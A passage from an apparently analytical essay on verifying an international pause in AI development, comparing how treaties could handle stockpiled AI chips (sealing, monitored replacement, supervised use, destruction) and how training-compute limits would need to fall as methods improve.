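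The treaty's reporting rules would not reveal such a diversion quickly. Each country has to update its register of clusters, with serial numbers where available, at least every 90 days. A government could remove the chips the day after an update and be more than halfway through the run before the next update was due. To hide the diversion, it would then have to falsify the register, and inspectors might not find out until they next opened a server.

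A determined government might not need the sealed chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips can be traced through public sources to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A diversion of 4,300 chips is less than half a per cent of that million. As the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls, guarding the warehouses does less good unless someone also finds the unaccounted-for chips.

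### How long other countries have to react

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available for a response changes during a pause in AI development. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop work on more capable AI but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed doubles more slowly, about once a year.

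If the follower secretly resumes its research on the first day of the pause, it reaches the leader's frozen level in 12 months. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7. The gap in ability between the two countries stays the same during the wait, but the follower has more chips to close it with.

A rule for responding to cheating that works at the start of a pause can be too slow later. Suppose the two countries agree that detecting a breakout within a year is good enough, which is true on the first day. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. Gan concludes that a long pause needs a response standard that tightens with time, an earlier planned restart or extra safeguards.

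In Gan's model, the time a follower needs to catch up shrinks as new chips are added, and the ageing of old chips doesn't prevent this. If an agreement stopped the stock of chips from growing, the follower's research would not speed up during the pause, and catching up would take just as long in the third year as in the first. A cap on production can therefore keep the time to respond from shrinking, which the ageing of stored chips can't. But Gan also assumes that a country honouring the pause makes no progress in its methods. If methods kept improving and spread, the time to respond would shrink even if the stock of chips stayed the same.

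Gan then asks when both countries would be willing to pay for the monitoring that deters cheating. As the response time shrinks, deterrence requires more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In the worked example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months into the pause, and if the cost doubles, the countries never sign.

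These dates are illustrative, as Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the gains and losses assigned to each country. The example also treats a temporary lead as a decisive win, although in the same simulation a leader that waits out a three-year pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first. The level of monitoring that deters cheating in the example would catch it in time in only about a third of cases. That is enough when each side cares about its average payoff, but it would not satisfy people who, like Scher and colleagues, think a single breakout could end in human extinction.

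### Sealing, replacing, supervising or destroying the chips

An agreement can handle aging chips in four ways. The costs below are for 100,000 H100s at 2026 rents and prices.

| Choice | Cost to the owner | Time to reverse it | What other countries must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | About $2.2 billion a year in lost rent | Days to months if the hall is intact, about a year if not | Seals, cameras and counts |
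| Replacement with monitored chips | At least $1.3 billion for new chips of the same speed | Days, plus the time to defeat the controls | Hardware that nobody has yet built |
| Supervised use | Some lost rent, plus the cost of inspection | Days, plus any work on the network | Continuous access to working machines |
| Destruction | $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion for the chips, plus future rent | Years, if nobody can buy more chips | One supervised event |

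Sealed storage is the easiest to check, because monitors only need to confirm that the building has no power. In Gan's terms, cheap monitoring also makes an agreement last longer. But storage preserves the ability to break out, which the agreement is meant to prevent. The owner loses rent every year, while other countries face a stockpile from which fewer and fewer chips would be enough for a breakout. Storage therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure while engineers develop something better.

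An owner could hand in old chips for destruction and receive fewer, newer ones with built-in monitoring. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 44,000 B200s, which would cost $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion, less than a year of lost rent. The exchange rate would need care, because matching 16-bit speed would give the owner about 24,700 Rubin chips, with more than twice the old stockpile's 8-bit speed. Matching 8-bit speed would give the owner about 11,300.

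Chips that can monitor themselves do not yet exist in a form that a treaty could use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. One of these is on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs. Ansari gives 18 months to 4 years for development and about 4 more years before enough of the new chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in total. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a dangerous model would have fallen at least 400-fold by then. Ansari's figures come from the same report by Onni Aarne and colleagues that Scher and colleagues use, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

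Engineers have proposed three ways to build the meter. One design puts thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of work and stopping when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another uses a separate guard processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. This is easier to protect, but a single break-in would defeat it. The cheapest design uses counters that H100s already contain, so it might work on chips in storage today. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters are meant for finding faults and firmware can access them.

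Ansari argues that a treaty should require only hardware that reveals a break-in, which is enough for nuclear inspectors, and not hardware that nobody can break into. This standard is reasonable when a breakout takes a year. But if training takes six days, the model may already exist by the time inspectors visit and find a broken seal, so the hardware would have to alert them immediately.

Replacement also depends on trust in the chips' designers. Most are American, and the Chinese government could reasonably suspect that the US government would control any chip that can report on its owner or shut itself off. The draft treaty would give control of remote deactivation to its Executive Council, on which both countries sit, but that would not rule out functions the designers may have hidden in the chips.

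Under **supervised use**, the chips keep earning money, and the hard work falls to inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Two suit old chips because inspectors could add them from the outside. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things like power use, so inspectors could compare both with the owner's declarations. Chips with poor built-in security might still need replacing before inspectors could rely on checks inside the chip.

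Baker and colleagues report that many of the devices for the technical layers have yet to be built or tested against someone trying to fool them, and that the strongest taps would need redesigned equipment around the chips. Whistleblower protection, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, the three layers that rely on people, could start sooner. Nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

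Baker and colleagues also designed their checks to detect activity on thousands of chips over several months. The 145-day run fits that description, but the six-day run on the same chips after three years does not. Inspectors at a working site would probably see such a run begin, since the chips would stop serving their usual customers. They would then have less than a week to act, plus whatever time the owner needed to restore fast links. The 5 per cent yearly loss in these examples suits working chips better than stored ones, but it barely affects the result.

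Destroying the chips is the only choice that reliably removes latent capacity. The draft treaty has a procedure for chips that owners discard, in which inspectors watch the destruction, issue a certificate and forbid the owner to salvage parts. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent on a larger scale. Its members declared 97 weapons factories and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so American owners would probably have a claim to compensation.

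Destroying part of a stockpile lengthens breakout time only temporarily if progress continues. If the government in the example destroyed nine-tenths of its chips, a breakout run would take ten times as long, but at threefold yearly progress the remaining tenth would match the original stockpile's initial capability after a little over two years. To hold the training time at 145 days, inspectors would have to supervise the destruction of about 65 per cent of the remaining chips every year, or 19 per cent if progress were 1.3-fold a year.

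Scher and colleagues decided against destroying the world's AI chips largely to keep existing AI in use. That reason is persuasive for chips running permitted models but weaker for sealed chips, which nobody is using. Keeping sealed chips does preserve the option of returning to normal if the agreement ends or better monitoring arrives, and destroying them would permanently remove that option.

The choice could change over time. A government might seal its chips while inspectors fit taps and sensors to one data hall after another, then bring each hall back into supervised use. Chips that still could not be made verifiable after, say, five years could be destroyed, starting with the oldest, whose owners would lose least. Owners would have to believe that sealing was meant to lead back to use rather than to destruction, or they would have a strong reason to hide chips at the start.

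### Limits that fall as methods improve

Instead of reducing the number of chips, an agreement can limit how people use them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a hard ceiling on training. The draft treaty has the strictest, at 10^24 FLOP, while one proposal sets it at 10^25 and two at 10^27. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, choosing 10^24 over 10^27 gains a little over six years, because by then a run at the lower ceiling would produce what a run at the higher one produces today. After that, a fixed ceiling allows everyone to train the kind of models it was meant to prevent.

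To keep the same capability out of reach, the draft treaty's ceiling would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. Sixteen H100s, which now need two years to reach the ceiling, could do the equivalent work in 27 days once methods had improved 27-fold. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to fall to eight chips. Halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress, and after three years the equivalent limit would be about half of one H100.

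Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body can immediately change the training ceiling, the cluster limit or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto, so either could bring back the old limit a month after a new method became known. A treaty could instead lower the limits on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to stop.

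A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, borrows from the Iran deal. Governments would first choose a breakout time, meaning how long a skilled and well-funded team should need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, and then set limits that produce that delay. The author wants at least two to three years, hoping the actual time would be at least one year. The margin is there because each new model helps build the next, so the final stretch goes faster than the earlier ones and is hard to predict.

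Under this scheme, the authority would adjust the limits whenever circumstances changed. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the authority would consider ordering the destruction of the most capable permitted model and reverting to the previous one. If somebody released a powerful model for anyone to download, the authority would cut the number of chips each organisation may hold. Model capability and chips can substitute for each other, so a pause that permitted a stronger model with a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permitted a weaker model with twice as many chips.

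If reassembly took no time, the two-year target would limit a government in the worked example to about 19,800 working H100s, or about 730 after three years of threefold annual progress. Five American companies owned roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which on paper could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about a day. No plausible cut in chip numbers would extend that to two years, so in the countries with the most chips, reassembly would have to provide nearly all of the delay.

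Destroying models is hard to verify, because inspectors can watch someone delete one copy without learning whether there is another. According to the proposal, deletion also can't push anyone back further than the best model already available for download. By its estimate, the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed models by only six to eight months.

Adjustable limits also need an agreed measure of progress. Researchers' estimates of the yearly improvement in methods range from 3 to 60 times, so a country that wanted to keep its chips running could cite a respectable study for a slow rate, while its rival could cite another for a fast one. Inspectors could make their own measurement from the medium-sized training runs that the draft treaty permits and monitors, by comparing what each new model can do with the computation it used. Scher and colleagues intend the monitoring partly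 for this purpose. The monitoring would detect only progress that people chose to use in monitored runs, so a schedule based on it would lag behind any advances a secret programme had made.
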